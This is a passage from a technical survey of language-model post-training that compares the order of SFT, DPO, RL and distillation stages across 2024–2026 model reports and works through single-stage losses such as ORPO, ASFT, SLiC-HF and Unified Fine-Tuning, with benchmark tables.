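Olmo 3 keeps the Tülu 3 order, with DPO before RL. For its reasoning model, Ai2 paired answers from a stronger model with answers from a weaker one in the same family, so the pairs teach better reasoning as well as preferences. If DPO raises the share of problems a model can solve, RL has more successes to reinforce, which is the opposite of the effect Meta worried about. Neither Ai2 nor Meta published a comparison of the same DPO and RL stages in both orders.

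Other researchers have treated the Ai2 order as the standard one. In *WildTrace*, Zhang, Liu and Wei (2026) tested whether anyone can detect which examples a model was trained on. They wanted a realistic pipeline, so they trained the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model with SFT on 2.15 million examples, then DPO on 260,000 pairs, then RL on 170,000 prompts. They did not claim that this order works better than another.

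After SFT, Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2 in a single RL stage, with no separate preference stage. The RL stage mixed tasks with checkable answers and tasks on which the model judged responses against written criteria, so preferences were one kind of reward among several.

The released Jais 2 and T-pro 2.0 models were trained without an RL stage. The Jais developers found that performance on complex instructions stopped improving as they added more supervised data, and concluded that SFT was not enough on its own. They then applied DPO and report that it improved instruction following in Arabic and English, but give no scores from before and after that stage. The introduction to *Jais 2* lists GRPO among the training methods, but a footnote explains that the team only experimented with it and did not use it in the released models.

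T-Tech's DPO stage resembles RL in that it trains on the model's own answers. For each of 100,000 instructions, the model wrote 16 answers, a reward model scored them, and the best and worst formed a pair. The pairs therefore target mistakes the model makes. *T-pro 2.0* cites lower overhead than online RL as the reason for this choice. The team found that midtraining on instructions alone gave better reasoning than midtraining on a mixture that included raw pretraining text, but it did not test the order of SFT and DPO.

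### Apertus 1.5: scores after every stage

Apertus 1.5 is the most useful of the 2026 recipes for this question because Xu and colleagues released a checkpoint from each main stage and measured what changed. They ran RL before preference training, as Meta had done. The RL stage used only rewards that a program could compute, for tasks such as math, code and instructions with formal constraints. For preference training, they then used DPO with a judge model to improve general quality.

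The 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models needed different DPO stages. The smaller model used only online DPO, in which the model writes several answers to each prompt during training and a judge picks the best and worst. When the team tried this on the larger model, its answers became short and brittle, so the team first ran offline DPO, which uses a fixed dataset of pairs, with answers from a pool of 24 models. RL had already cut the larger model's average answer on three chat tests from 367 tokens to 253. Online DPO alone did not reverse this, possibly because it chooses only among the model's own answers. After the preference stage, the average was 495 tokens.

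These are some of the larger model's scores, with long reasoning switched off. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge, BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) tests reasoning, and AlpacaEval uses a model to judge chat answers.

| After stage | MMLU-Pro | BBH | IFEval | AlpacaEval | MATH-500 | HumanEval (code) | Average of 37 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 46.3 | 72.4 | 83.5 | 22.6 | 44.2 | 89.6 | 52.2 |
| RL | 44.4 | 75.2 | 90.8 | 25.9 | 56.2 | 91.8 | 55.3 |
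| DPO | 56.9 | 66.7 | 89.8 | 59.4 | 63.2 | 88.6 | 61.2 |

After DPO, the model kept most of its instruction-following gains from RL, and its math scores continued to improve. Its AlpacaEval score more than doubled, though some of that gain may reflect longer answers, which judge models often favor. The average score rose by almost 6 points, which obscured an 8.5-point drop in BBH to below its level before RL.

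Xu and colleagues also set aside six benchmarks that they never used to choose checkpoints. On these, DPO raised the larger model's average by only 0.7 points. None of the six tests chat, where DPO helped most, so the larger gain in the main table may still be real. But the small gain suggests that the preference stage improved knowledge and math in general by less than the main table indicates.

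The team applied different combinations of later stages to one SFT checkpoint of the smaller model, as a partial test of which stages matter. The IFEval score rose from 80.2 after SFT to 85.8 with RL alone, 86.1 with online DPO alone and 89.6 with RL followed by online DPO. With offline DPO alone, it was 80.0. The score on Multi-IF, a multilingual test with several turns, rose from 74.0 to 83.0 with RL, 81.4 with online DPO and 84.5 with both. The gains in instruction following from RL and online DPO overlap a good deal, but each stage adds something to the other.

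The experiment did not test online DPO followed by RL, so it shows that the second stage is worth running but leaves open whether it should come second. The comparison was also slightly uneven, because the run with online DPO alone sampled 8 answers per prompt, while the released model's DPO stage sampled 12.

With long reasoning on, the smaller model's score on HumanEval, a coding test, fell from 51.4 after SFT to 38.0 after RL, 32.6 after DPO and 26.2 after the final stage. With long reasoning off, the score stayed between 83 and 86. Neither of the last two stages trained with long reasoning, so neither directly protected performance in that mode. However, the model's averages with long reasoning on rose from 50.0 to 55.1 on the 15 tests that guided development and from 46.8 to 49.3 on four held-out tests.

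The final stage trains the smaller model to follow the Apertus charter, a published list of principles for the models' behavior. A judge model reads the smaller model's answer together with the charter and writes feedback. The smaller model then scores the tokens of its original answer with the feedback in its context, and training moves it toward giving the same scores when it sees only the prompt. The team kept this stage to 117 steps at a very low learning rate to preserve earlier skills. The model's score on the team's measure of agreement with the charter rose from 56.8 to 66.7, and its score on MATH-500 fell from 54.2 to 50.2.

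The team dropped this stage from the larger model because early runs damaged its math ability. After the release, the team traced the damage to mismatched tokenizer settings in the DPO run and the charter run. With the settings fixed, training was stable, but agreement with the charter rose by only 2.4 percent. Apparent forgetting in stage-by-stage scores can therefore be an engineering error in the handoff between stages.

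### Stages that repair earlier ones

Apertus 1.5 also added a second SFT stage before RL to restore the models' ability to handle long inputs. The pretrained models could accept up to 262,144 tokens, but the first SFT stage used sequences of at most 16,384. After that stage, the smaller model's score on RULER, a test of finding information in long inputs, had fallen from 54.8 to 8.3 at the longest length, while its scores on short inputs hadn't changed. The second stage used sequences up to the full length, but about 69 percent of its tokens came from short examples, including some of the original SFT text, to keep the model from losing other skills.

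This loss occurred during supervised training, before any preference data was used. The SFT examples never required the model to use text from far back in its input, but training on them changed how it did so. The loss was larger than any the DPO stage caused in the same models, and a developer who tested only short inputs would not have noticed it.

The first post-training stage of Jais 2 continues pretraining on new specialized text, but half the data comes from the original pretraining set to guard against forgetting. InstructGPT's training had similarly mixed pretraining updates into RL.

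Zhipu's team placed its repair step at the end. It ran RL on reasoning, then on agent tasks such as software engineering, then on general behavior. The reasoning stage mixed math, science, code and reasoning with tools in roughly equal parts, and the team reports stable gains in all four. The general stage combined fixed rules, reward models and judgments by language models. It also used answers by human experts, because training only on model-written text tended to produce verbose, formulaic prose. The general stage therefore served much of the purpose of preference training, after RL on reasoning and agent tasks.

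*GLM-5* says it uses a final distillation stage because optimizing different objectives in sequence can steadily degrade earlier skills. Checkpoints from earlier stages serve as teachers. This is unusually direct testimony from a major developer that a sequence of RL stages causes forgetting, since the developer added a stage to address it. But the paper doesn't report how much skill was lost at each stage or how much distillation restored, and it gives no reason for putting agent tasks after reasoning.

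Yang and colleagues put distillation in the middle of Nemotron-Cascade 2, after two RL stages and before RLHF. They describe it as a point of stabilization. RL on checkable tasks had often made the model's reasoning shorter and less varied, which hurt math, much as it shortened answers in Apertus 1.5. They ran instruction-following RL first partly because it would produce a strong teacher for distillation. Four more RL stages followed distillation, with no further repair step after them.

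NVIDIA trains its main Nemotron 3 models on all RL environments at once. In a 2025 white paper, the company reported that this was more stable than training in stages, which had degraded some skills. Nemotron-Cascade 2, which was trained in stages, started from the same pretrained model as Nemotron 3 Nano and scores higher on nearly all the benchmarks that Yang and colleagues list. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of staging, because the two models also had different SFT data and only Nemotron-Cascade 2's recipe included a distillation step to repair the damage from staging.

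Distillation is now a common stage. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (Zhang, 2026) lists it in the public reports on Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4. Not all of these stages repair forgetting. Qwen3's developers used distillation to pass skills from large models to small ones, and other teams use it to combine several specialist models. So a recipe that ends in distillation is not by itself evidence that the earlier stages erased one another's effects.

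### How much the published orders can settle

The case for putting SFT first is the strongest, but developers still disagree about how large the SFT stage should be. Meta and Alibaba deliberately kept the supervised stage before RL small, while Yang and colleagues used about 26 million examples. In an experiment on Apertus 1.5 that bears on this dispute, Xu and colleagues ran 200 steps of text-only RL from two SFT models, both trained on written reasoning for text problems. One had also been trained on images and audio, with reasoning about some of them. This model started ahead in math and reasoning and kept or extended its lead, so the extra supervised training did not hinder RL. The experiment covered one model size, with a single run per condition, and did not compare a small SFT stage with a large one on the same kind of data.

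The position of preference training seems to depend on what each stage damages. RL on checkable answers can make a model terse or careless about style, which is a reason to run preference training afterward. But preference training can lower math scores, which favors the opposite order. Both arguments are plausible and have examples behind them. In either order, no later stage can repair the damage done by the last one.

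Most developers published a single order with no comparison to alternatives. Meta gave a reason for Llama 4's order but reported no test of it. The accounts of GLM-5, Jais 2, Kimi K2 and T-pro 2.0 contain no test of order either. Apertus 1.5 and Tülu 3 come with useful partial comparisons, and the two Nemotron-Cascade papers use opposite orders for instruction following and RLHF. A full test would require rerunning a long pipeline for every order and tuning the settings separately each time. Few developers have a reason to do this once they have a model good enough to release.

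Closed laboratories disclose much less. OpenAI withheld the training method and the construction of the dataset from its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (2025) lists human feedback, training on written principles and character training, but not their order or the amount of data. Xu and colleagues similarly complain that developers of the strongest openly released models typically publish the weights without the data, code or recipes. Industry pipelines may well fork and merge as Lambert and Timbers describe, but outsiders can't check this stage by stage. The recipes that researchers can examine come disproportionately from universities, nonprofits and companies with open models, so agreement among these recipes is weak evidence about how the strongest systems were made.

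## The case for one combined objective

Single-stage methods add a preference term to the supervised loss and optimize both for the whole run. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) developed the best-known one, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which trains a pretrained model directly on preference pairs without a reference model.

### Why SFT also makes rejected answers more likely

Hong and colleagues began by fine-tuning OPT-350M, an open pretrained model with 350 million parameters, on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The dataset contains pairs of assistant replies, and a person chose the better reply in each pair. The researchers trained only on the chosen replies, but the probability of the rejected replies rose too, and some became more probable than the chosen ones.

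SFT doesn't directly penalize answers other than the demonstrated one. Two replies to the same prompt have a lot in common, such as topic, format and the general manner of an assistant, so training that makes one more likely tends to make the other more likely too. A staged pipeline therefore uses part of its preference stage to push down answers that SFT has just pushed up. Hong and colleagues proposed adding a mild penalty on the rejected answer while the model is still learning from the chosen one.

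Few developers would have expected SFT alone to teach the preference, which is why their pipelines have a preference stage. The experiment is a reason to try merging the two stages, but only a comparison of merged and staged training would show which is better.

### The ORPO loss, step by step

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, which is close to zero for any long answer. ORPO uses the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead:

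P(y | x) = exp(average log-probability of the tokens in y)

A two-token answer whose tokens have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 gets P = √0.16 = 0.4. The next step turns P into odds:

odds(y) = P / (1 − P)

An answer with P = 0.5 has odds of 1. The length adjustment matters because if P were close to zero, 1 − P would be close to 1 and the odds would be almost the same as the probability.

With P⁺ for the chosen answer and P⁻ for the rejected one, the full loss is:

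ORPO loss = average of [ −log P⁺ − λ · log σ( log(odds⁺/odds⁻) ) ]

The first part of ORPO's loss is the SFT loss on the chosen answer, averaged over its tokens. The second, the preference term, falls as the ratio of the chosen answer's odds to the rejected answer's odds rises. ORPO's λ multiplies only the preference term, whereas Fernando and colleagues use two weights that add up to 1. A λ of 0.25 in ORPO is equivalent to a weight of 0.2 on the preference term in their convention.

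Suppose the chosen answer has P⁺ = 0.5 and the rejected one has P⁻ = 0.25. The odds are 1 and 1/3, so the odds ratio is 3. The preference term is −log σ(log 3) = −log(3/4) = 0.288. The SFT term is −log 0.5 = 0.693. With λ = 0.25, the total loss is 0.693 + 0.25 × 0.288 = 0.765.

The update that lowers the preference term is a product of two factors:

δ · [ ∇log P⁺/(1 − P⁺) − ∇log P⁻/(1 − P⁻) ], where δ = 1/(1 + odds⁺/odds⁻)

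(Hong and colleagues print this expression as the gradient itself, omitting a minus sign.) The factor δ measures how wrong the model's current ranking is. It approaches 0 when the chosen answer is far more likely than the rejected one and 1 when the reverse is true. The factor in brackets raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one, each with its own multiplier.

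In the example, δ is 1/4 and the multipliers are 2 for the chosen answer and 1.33 for the rejected one. Scaled by λ, the preference term pushes the chosen answer up with strength 0.125 and the rejected one down with strength 0.083. The SFT term adds 1 to the upward push, making it 1.125, while the downward push stays at 0.083. If the two probabilities were swapped, so that the model favored the rejected answer, δ would be 3/4 and the downward push would grow to 0.375.

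The 1 − P in the denominators strengthens the update when an answer's probability is high, although Hong and colleagues write that it does so when the probability is low. The multiplier is 1.01 at P = 0.01 and 10 at P = 0.9, so the penalty is strongest on rejected answers that the model is already likely to write.

They chose odds over plain probabilities to keep the penalty mild. A loss based on the ratio P⁺/P⁻ needs a larger contrast between the two answers to reach the same low value. In the example, that ratio is 2, which would make the preference term 0.405 instead of 0.288. When they trained with the probability ratio on UltraFeedback, a set of about 60,000 answer pairs rated by GPT-4, the average log-probability of rejected answers quickly fell below −4, which corresponds to a probability of less than 2 percent per token. With the odds ratio, it fell that far only after the model began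 to overfit.

### Choosing λ

The two parts of the loss can still conflict. Hong and colleagues trained Mistral 7B, an open model, with three values of λ. At 0.1, the chosen answers became more probable, but the rejected ones did not become less probable. At 0.5, the chosen answers became more probable and the rejected ones less probable. At 1.0, both became less probable, though the gap between them widened.

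*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) explains how a preference loss can lower the answer it is meant to favor. For DPO, one small training step changes the log-probability of the chosen answer by roughly

C · ( ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺ · g⁻ )

where g⁺ and g⁻ are the gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities and C is a positive number. When the answers are similar, their gradients point in similar directions and the second term is large. If it exceeds the first, the chosen answer loses probability along with the rejected one. The same coupling affects any loss that depends on a margin between two answers, including ORPO's preference term. The supervised part of ORPO adds a steady upward push on the chosen answer, which at λ = 1.0 was apparently not enough.

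The choice of λ also affected what the model was good at. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions that GPT-4 grades, the model with λ = 1.0 did worse than the one with λ = 0.1 on extraction, math and reasoning, but better on humanities, science and roleplay. A single run therefore still involves a trade-off, which the developer has to settle in advance by choosing λ.

### What dropping a stage saves

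ORPO uses no reference model, so it keeps one network in memory instead of two. For each preference pair, DPO runs the trained model and the reference on both answers, which takes four forward passes, while ORPO needs two. ORPO also skips the separate supervised run, so researchers don't have to tune that run or decide when to end it.

The savings are smaller than these counts suggest. Both methods do the same work in the backward passes that compute the gradient. The reference model never changes, so a developer with a fixed set of pairs can compute its probabilities once and store them. *ASFT* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports the saving for a close relative of ORPO that also has no reference model. Training took 13 percent less time and 16.7 percent less peak memory than with methods that use one.

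In some of the ORPO experiments, longer training offset the savings. Hong and colleagues trained the OPT, Phi-2 and Llama-2 models for up to ten passes through the data and kept the checkpoint with the lowest evaluation loss. Their staged baselines had one pass of SFT and up to three of DPO. For Mistral, ORPO needed only one pass.

### ORPO's results in 2024

The main test was AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, prefers a model's answer to one from GPT-4. Hong and colleagues trained the ORPO models only on UltraFeedback.

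| Pretrained model | Further training | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | SFT | 0.11 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | SFT, then DPO | 0.78 |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | ORPO, λ = 0.25 | 6.35 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | SFT, then DPO | No usable outputs |
| Llama-2 (7B) | Meta's own chat training, with RLHF | 4.96 |
| Llama-2 (7B) | ORPO, λ = 0.2 | 9.44 |
| Mistral (7B) | SFT, then DPO (Zephyr-β) | 10.99 |
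| Mistral (7B) | ORPO, λ = 0.1 | 11.33 |
| Mistral (7B) | ORPO on a cleaned version of the data | 12.20 |

These numbers were striking for a method with one stage and one dataset, but the comparison with staged training is weaker than it looks. Hong and colleagues could not evaluate the outputs of their own two-stage Llama-2 model. They took this as support for ORPO, which learned the task from the same limited data, but it could equally mean that something went wrong in the baseline, since many other teams have trained Llama-2 with SFT and DPO. They also report how similar a two-stage Llama-2 model's answers were to one another, so at least one such model produced answers they could analyze. The Phi-2 baseline was almost as poor, with a win rate under 1 percent.

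Zephyr, trained by a team at Hugging Face, is the only strong two-stage model in the table. Its SFT stage used UltraChat, a collection of synthetic conversations, and its DPO stage used UltraFeedback. ORPO beat it by 0.3 points when trained on the original data and by 1.2 when trained on the cleaned data, with standard errors of about 1 point on each score. On the older version of AlpacaEval, Zephyr-β won 90.6 percent of comparisons, compared with 87.9 percent for ORPO trained on the original data and 91.4 percent for ORPO trained on the cleaned data. Overall, ORPO matched a good two-stage model with less data.

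In tests on smaller models, a reward model compared ORPO's answers with those of SFT followed by DPO. On HH-RLHF, it rated ORPO's answers higher 41.7 percent of the time with 125 million parameters, 49.4 percent with 350 million and 70.9 percent with 1.3 billion. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 48.8, 50.5 and 57.8 percent. Hong and colleagues interpret this as an advantage that grows with model size, but they did not test models above 7 billion parameters.

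When asked the same question several times, the Phi-2 model trained with ORPO gave more similar answers than the one trained with DPO, but its answers to different questions varied more.

All these models are now old. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) later retested ORPO in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* and found that its preference term worked better after a separate SFT stage than in the one-stage form that Hong and colleagues had proposed.

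### ASFT: two separate probabilities instead of a ratio

ASFT, or aligned supervised fine-tuning, merges the same two aims and needs the same data, a chosen and a rejected answer to each prompt. It does not compare the answers with each other. It raises the probability of the chosen one and lowers that of the rejected one independently:

ASFT loss = average of [ −log P⁺ + λ · ( −log P⁺ − log(1 − P⁻) ) ]

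(Wang, Sun and colleagues use β for the weight λ.) The chosen answer appears twice, so the loss amounts to SFT with a slightly larger weight plus a penalty on the rejected answer.

Gorbatovski and colleagues worked out how this relates to ORPO. The ORPO preference term can also be written as

−log [ P⁺(1 − P⁻) ] + log [ P⁺(1 − P⁻) + P⁻(1 − P⁺) ]

The first part is the ASFT preference term. The second part is the logarithm of a number no greater than 1, so it is never positive. The ASFT loss is therefore an upper bound on the ORPO loss for any pair and any λ. In the worked example, the preference term is −log(0.5 × 0.75) = 0.981 for ASFT and 0.288 for ORPO, and the total loss is 0.938 for ASFT and 0.765 for ORPO. The formula also has −log P⁺ inside the preference term, which led Gorbatovski and colleagues to suspect that the extra SFT term in both methods was redundant.

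The ASFT preference term is an upper bound on the ORPO preference term, but it can fall while the ORPO term rises. Suppose training raises the probability of the chosen answer from 0.1 to 0.5 and that of the rejected answer from 0.05 to 0.4. The ASFT term improves from 2.35 to 1.20, while the ORPO term worsens from 0.39 to 0.51 because the odds ratio drops from 2.1 to 1.5. Both answers also became more probable in the OPT-350M experiment.

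Wang and colleagues argue for ASFT by comparing slopes of the loss. When the chosen answer is more probable than the rejected one, a pairwise loss such as DPO's has a steeper slope with respect to the rejected answer's probability than the chosen answer's. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.25, it is twice as steep. They conclude that such losses suppress bad answers faster than they teach good ones. But this conclusion depends on measuring slopes against probability. Measured against log-probability, which is closer to what training adjusts, a pairwise loss pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down with equal strength. On that scale, ASFT's preference term pushes the chosen answer up with a constant strength of 1, and its push on the rejected answer weakens as that answer becomes unlikely.

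The ASFT experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already put through its full post-training, so they do not test whether ASFT can replace a supervised stage. ASFT reached a 32.5 percent win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, compared with 31.8 for DPO, 28.4 for ORPO and 21.9 for the model before further training. On MT-Bench the methods scored almost the same, and the team reports that ASFT made more errors on math problems.

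### SLiC-HF: a supervised term that can use other data

A year before ORPO, a team at Google had combined a ranking loss with a supervised one. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, trained models to summarize Reddit posts with the loss

SLiC-HF loss = max(0, m − log π(y⁺ | x) + log π(y⁻ | x)) − λ · log π(y* | x)

The first part of the loss is zero once the log-probability of the chosen summary exceeds that of the rejected one by the margin m, set to 1, so the pair no longer affects training. The second part is ordinary SFT on a target summary y*, which holds the model close to its starting point without keeping a frozen copy in memory.

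The target y* can come from outside the preference pair, either as a human-written summary from the original supervised dataset, which had 117,000 training examples, or as the best of the model's own samples. SLiC-HF can therefore include separate demonstrations in its objective, which ORPO does not. SLiC-HF still has an initial supervised stage, since training starts from an SFT model, but it combines further SFT with the preference stage.

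Zhao and colleagues had a 770-million-parameter SFT model write eight summaries of each post, ranked them with a larger model trained on 64,000 human preferences, and used the resulting pairs for SLiC-HF training. The ranking model rated the SFT model's summaries above the human-written ones 45 percent of the time. Further SFT on the best-ranked samples raised this to 65 percent, and SLiC-HF raised it to 86 percent. This measure favors SLiC-HF because the same ranking model picked its training pairs, but human raters also preferred SLiC-HF. In a four-way comparison on 100 posts, they chose its summary 73 percent of the time, the human-written one 13 percent, and each of the two SFT versions 5 percent.

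Human raters also preferred SLiC-HF's summaries to those of a 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO, by 66 to 34 percent. But SLiC-HF's summaries were longer, and at similar lengths the two were about even.

The source of the supervised target made little difference, with a win rate of 86.2 percent for human-written summaries and 85.5 percent for the model's own best samples. On this task, the original demonstrations were not essential once the model had learned from them. However, summarization is a narrow skill, and the demonstrations and preferences concerned the same kind of prompt, so the experiment did not test whether a supervised term would protect unrelated skills.

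### Intuitive Fine-Tuning: demonstrations without pairs

Hua, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Intuitive Fine-Tuning*, tried to get the benefits of preference training from demonstrations alone. They argue that SFT gives the model unrealistic practice. In training, the model predicts each token of an example answer from a perfect beginning that someone else wrote, but in use it has to continue from its own earlier tokens, mistakes included. Preference methods come closer to real use because they judge whole answers, often ones that a model wrote.

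Intuitive Fine-Tuning changes the context the model sees during training. Each step blends the correct preceding token with the token the model would have predicted there. The model's share of the blend is λ, which does not weigh one loss against another. For every position, the loss adds up the errors from there to the end of the answer, so the first token's error counts once, the second's twice, and so on. Hua and colleagues intend this loss to teach the model how early choices affect what follows.

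Intuitive Fine-Tuning needs no rejected answers, reference model or reward model. It was compared with other methods on Mistral 7B. The runs that started from the pretrained model used UltraFeedback. Among these, SFT and Intuitive Fine-Tuning use only one answer per prompt, so they got 60,000 extra UltraChat examples to even out the volume of data. The staged runs started from a model that had already had SFT on 200,000 UltraChat examples. The scores below are AlpacaEval 2 win rates, corrected for answer length.

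| Method | From the pretrained model (%) | After an SFT stage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.67 | 7.14 |
| DPO | 8.58 | 13.72 |
| ORPO | 12.34 | 12.27 |
| Intuitive Fine-Tuning | 13.27 | 14.34 |

The supervised stage helped DPO a great deal but did not help ORPO, as Hong and colleagues would have predicted. When trained from the pretrained model, ORPO also beat plain SFT by almost 4 points even though the SFT model had extra demonstrations, which suggests that the preference term helps.

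The result for Intuitive Fine-Tuning is more surprising, since it scored close to SFT followed by DPO without using preference data. But it lagged behind DPO on some multiple-choice tests, scoring 56.7 against 61.9 on the ARC science questions when both started from the pretrained model. Hua and colleagues tested one 7-billion-parameter model and say that larger and more varied models remain to be explored. The method also has the reverse of ORPO's weakness, because it cannot learn from rejected answers. A developer who has paid for human comparisons would have to discard the rejected answer in each one.

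### Unified Fine-Tuning: demonstrations as top-scoring feedback

*UFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2024), by a Salesforce-led team, uses one loss for both demonstrations and preference data. It treats each demonstration as an answer that a judge has given the highest possible score. Preference data already comes with scores, so the two datasets can be merged.

The method, Unified Fine-Tuning, builds on the formula for the reward in DPO but leaves out the term in Z(x). The reward that the model implicitly assigns to an answer is then β · log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)], where the reference π₀ is the pretrained model. This reward applies to a single answer, so training does not need pairs. In the version that the team works through, the loss is the squared difference between the score and the squashed reward:

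loss = average of [ σ( β · log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] ) − score ]²

The model and the reference start out identical, so σ(0) = 0.5 and the loss on a demonstration, which has a score of 1, is 0.25. As in SFT, the loss falls as the demonstration becomes more probable. Training makes an answer with a score of 0 less probable and should leave one with a score of 0.5 where the pretrained model had it. Unlike in SFT, the push to raise a demonstration's probability weakens as that probability climbs above the reference's. The team credits this link to the pretrained model for preserving old abilities better.

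The Unified Fine-Tuning experiments used 20,000 UltraChat examples as demonstrations and 20,000 rated answers from HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset, as feedback. The staged baselines were trained with SFT on the demonstrations and then with one of three preference methods on the feedback. One of these methods, UNA, has the same loss as Unified Fine-Tuning, so it gives the most direct comparison between one stage and two. TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions.

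| Model and training | IFEval | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT | 29.5 | 51.1 | 8.07 | 908 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT then DPO | 26.6 | 47.8 | 1.05 | 5,654 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT then UNA | 26.8 | 49.5 | 1.34 | 4,945 |
| Mistral 7B, unified | 46.0 | 54.1 | 8.28 | 1,317 |
| Qwen 32B, SFT | 47.5 | 58.8 | 8.34 | 2,800 |
| Qwen 32B, SFT then DPO | 47.5 | 58.5 | 9.83 | 2,664 |
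| Qwen 32B, SFT then UNA | 57.3 | 62.7 | 13.75 | 1,328 |
| Qwen 32B, unified | 64.1 | 66.7 | 13.79 | 1,307 |

For Mistral, DPO undid much of what SFT had taught. The answers grew almost as long as the base model's, which averaged 6,554, and the AlpacaEval score fell sharply. This doesn't settle the case against separate stages, because the data or the training settings probably caused the drop, not the order of the stages. When Hua and colleagues ran the same two methods on the same base model with other data, DPO roughly doubled the score.

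The Qwen results are more informative because the staged baselines worked properly. The unified model still scored about 7 points higher on IFEval and 4 higher on TruthfulQA than SFT followed by UNA, and the two were level on AlpacaEval. The team concludes that staging does less harm as models get larger.

Combining the data into one set also requires the developer to choose a balance between demonstrations and feedback. The team held the feedback at 20,000 examples and varied the demonstrations from 16,000 to 260,000. The Mistral model's TruthfulQA score fell from 56.7 to 50.2 as the share of demonstrations grew, while its IFEval score fluctuated without a trend. The ratio of the two datasets thus plays much the same role as λ in ORPO.

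### Where a large demonstration set fits

ORPO and ASFT both compute the supervised term of their loss on the chosen answer in a preference pair, so they can use only demonstrations that come with a rejected answer. Developers usually have far more demonstrations than pairs (about a hundred times as many for Jais 2), and an ORPO run on the pairs would leave the other demonstrations unused.

| Method | What it can learn from | What it cannot use as it stands | Starting point in its tests |
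|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | Preference pairs | Demonstrations without a rejected answer | Pretrained model |
| ASFT | Preference pairs | Demonstrations without a rejected answer | Model with full post-training |
| SLiC-HF | Pairs and separate demonstrations | Nothing, but it needs an SFT stage first | SFT model |
| Intuitive Fine-Tuning | Demonstrations | Rejected answers | Pretrained and SFT models |
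| Unified Fine-Tuning | Scored answers | Demonstrations, until someone assigns them a score | Pretrained model |

A developer can convert demonstrations into preference data, but every conversion adds an assumption. Hua and colleagues note that several methods use the demonstration as the chosen answer and the model's own attempt as the rejected one, which works while the model is worse than the demonstrators. Unified Fine-Tuning instead treats every demonstration as deserving the highest score, even if it is poorly written.

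Both assumptions can fail. In the SLiC-HF experiments, human raters chose the trained model's summary more than five times as often as the human-written reference. Treating those references as top-scoring or chosen answers would have trained the model toward summaries that people liked less than its own.

Conversion also means that a supervised dataset is used as preference data, even if the developer assembled it to teach facts, languages or code. A weighted sum of the SFT and DPO losses avoids this by keeping each dataset in its original form, with its own loss.

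## The case for mixing or alternating the two objectives

Developers who have both demonstrations and preference data can train on both in one run, using a separate loss for each dataset so that neither has to be converted into the other's format. They can add the losses at every step (mixing) or switch between them from one step to the next (alternating). In the earlier example with two weights, repeated rounds of A and B moved steadily toward the joint solution. Alternating makes those rounds as short as possible, so damage one objective does to the other lasts a few steps instead of a whole stage.

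### Keeping an old objective during a new stage

OpenAI used a limited version of this idea in InstructGPT. To reverse the test-score losses that RLHF had caused, Ouyang and colleagues mixed pretraining updates into the PPO run, so that it maximized

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) + γ · (average log-probability of pretraining text)

where γ sets the weight of the added term. Contractors rated the resulting models about as highly as those from plain PPO, so the recovered scores cost almost nothing in the quality that RLHF was supposed to improve. But the added term only rehearses pretraining. The RL run contained no demonstrations, so what the supervised stage had taught depended on the starting weights and the KL penalty.

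DPO users often add a different term, a supervised loss that keeps the chosen answers from losing probability, as Llama 3's developers did. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, studied a version with a weight of 0.5:

loss = DPO loss + 0.5 · (SFT loss on the chosen answer)

Both losses use log-probabilities averaged over the tokens of an answer. Yuan trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on tasks about company financial filings, with 549 preference pairs and eight random seeds. The training used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices.

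The chosen answers stayed about as probable as under the reference model. More than 96 percent of the growing gap between chosen and rejected answers came from pushing the rejected ones down. The effect on three other measures of skill was uneven:

| Task | In the SFT examples? | In the preference pairs? | Change in accuracy during DPO (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting three fields from a filing | No | No | −0.55 |
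| Writing a tool call in JSON | Yes | Yes | −3.52 |
| Naming the category of a request | Yes | No | −30 |

The supervised stage had taught the category labels, but no preference pair contained one, so the added supervised loss on the chosen answers gave the model no practice at them. Missing practice can't be the whole explanation, because the preference pairs didn't cover extraction either, and the model kept that skill. Yuan suggests that damage depends on how far a task's format is from the long, wordy answers that the preference pairs favored, and a bare label is about as far as possible. Yuan ran no comparison without the supervised loss, so we can't tell from the study how much it helped. But the results show that a supervised loss on the chosen answers can fail to protect a skill learned in an earlier supervised stage, which is a reason to keep training on the demonstrations themselves.

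### What the theorem on sequential training proves

Fernando and colleagues keep both datasets. They first prove that, for some datasets, running DPO and then SFT for the same number of steps each leaves the mixed loss above its minimum by at least a constant. This holds for every λ strictly between 0 and 1 once the stages are long enough.

The theorem concerns a simplified model in which the probability of an answer is proportional to exp(θ · φ). The vector φ describes the prompt and answer, and training adjusts only θ. A language model fits this description if a developer trains only its last layer.

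The proof uses a single weight θ, one preference pair and one demonstration, with two possible answers to each prompt. The two losses are

DPO loss = log(1 + e^(θ/2 + 5))

SFT loss = log(1 + e^(−θ/2))

| θ | DPO loss | SFT loss | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.69 | 5.01 | 2.85 |
| −5 | 2.58 | 2.58 | 2.58 |
| 0 | 5.01 | 0.69 | 2.85 |
| 10 | 10.00 | 0.01 | 5.00 |

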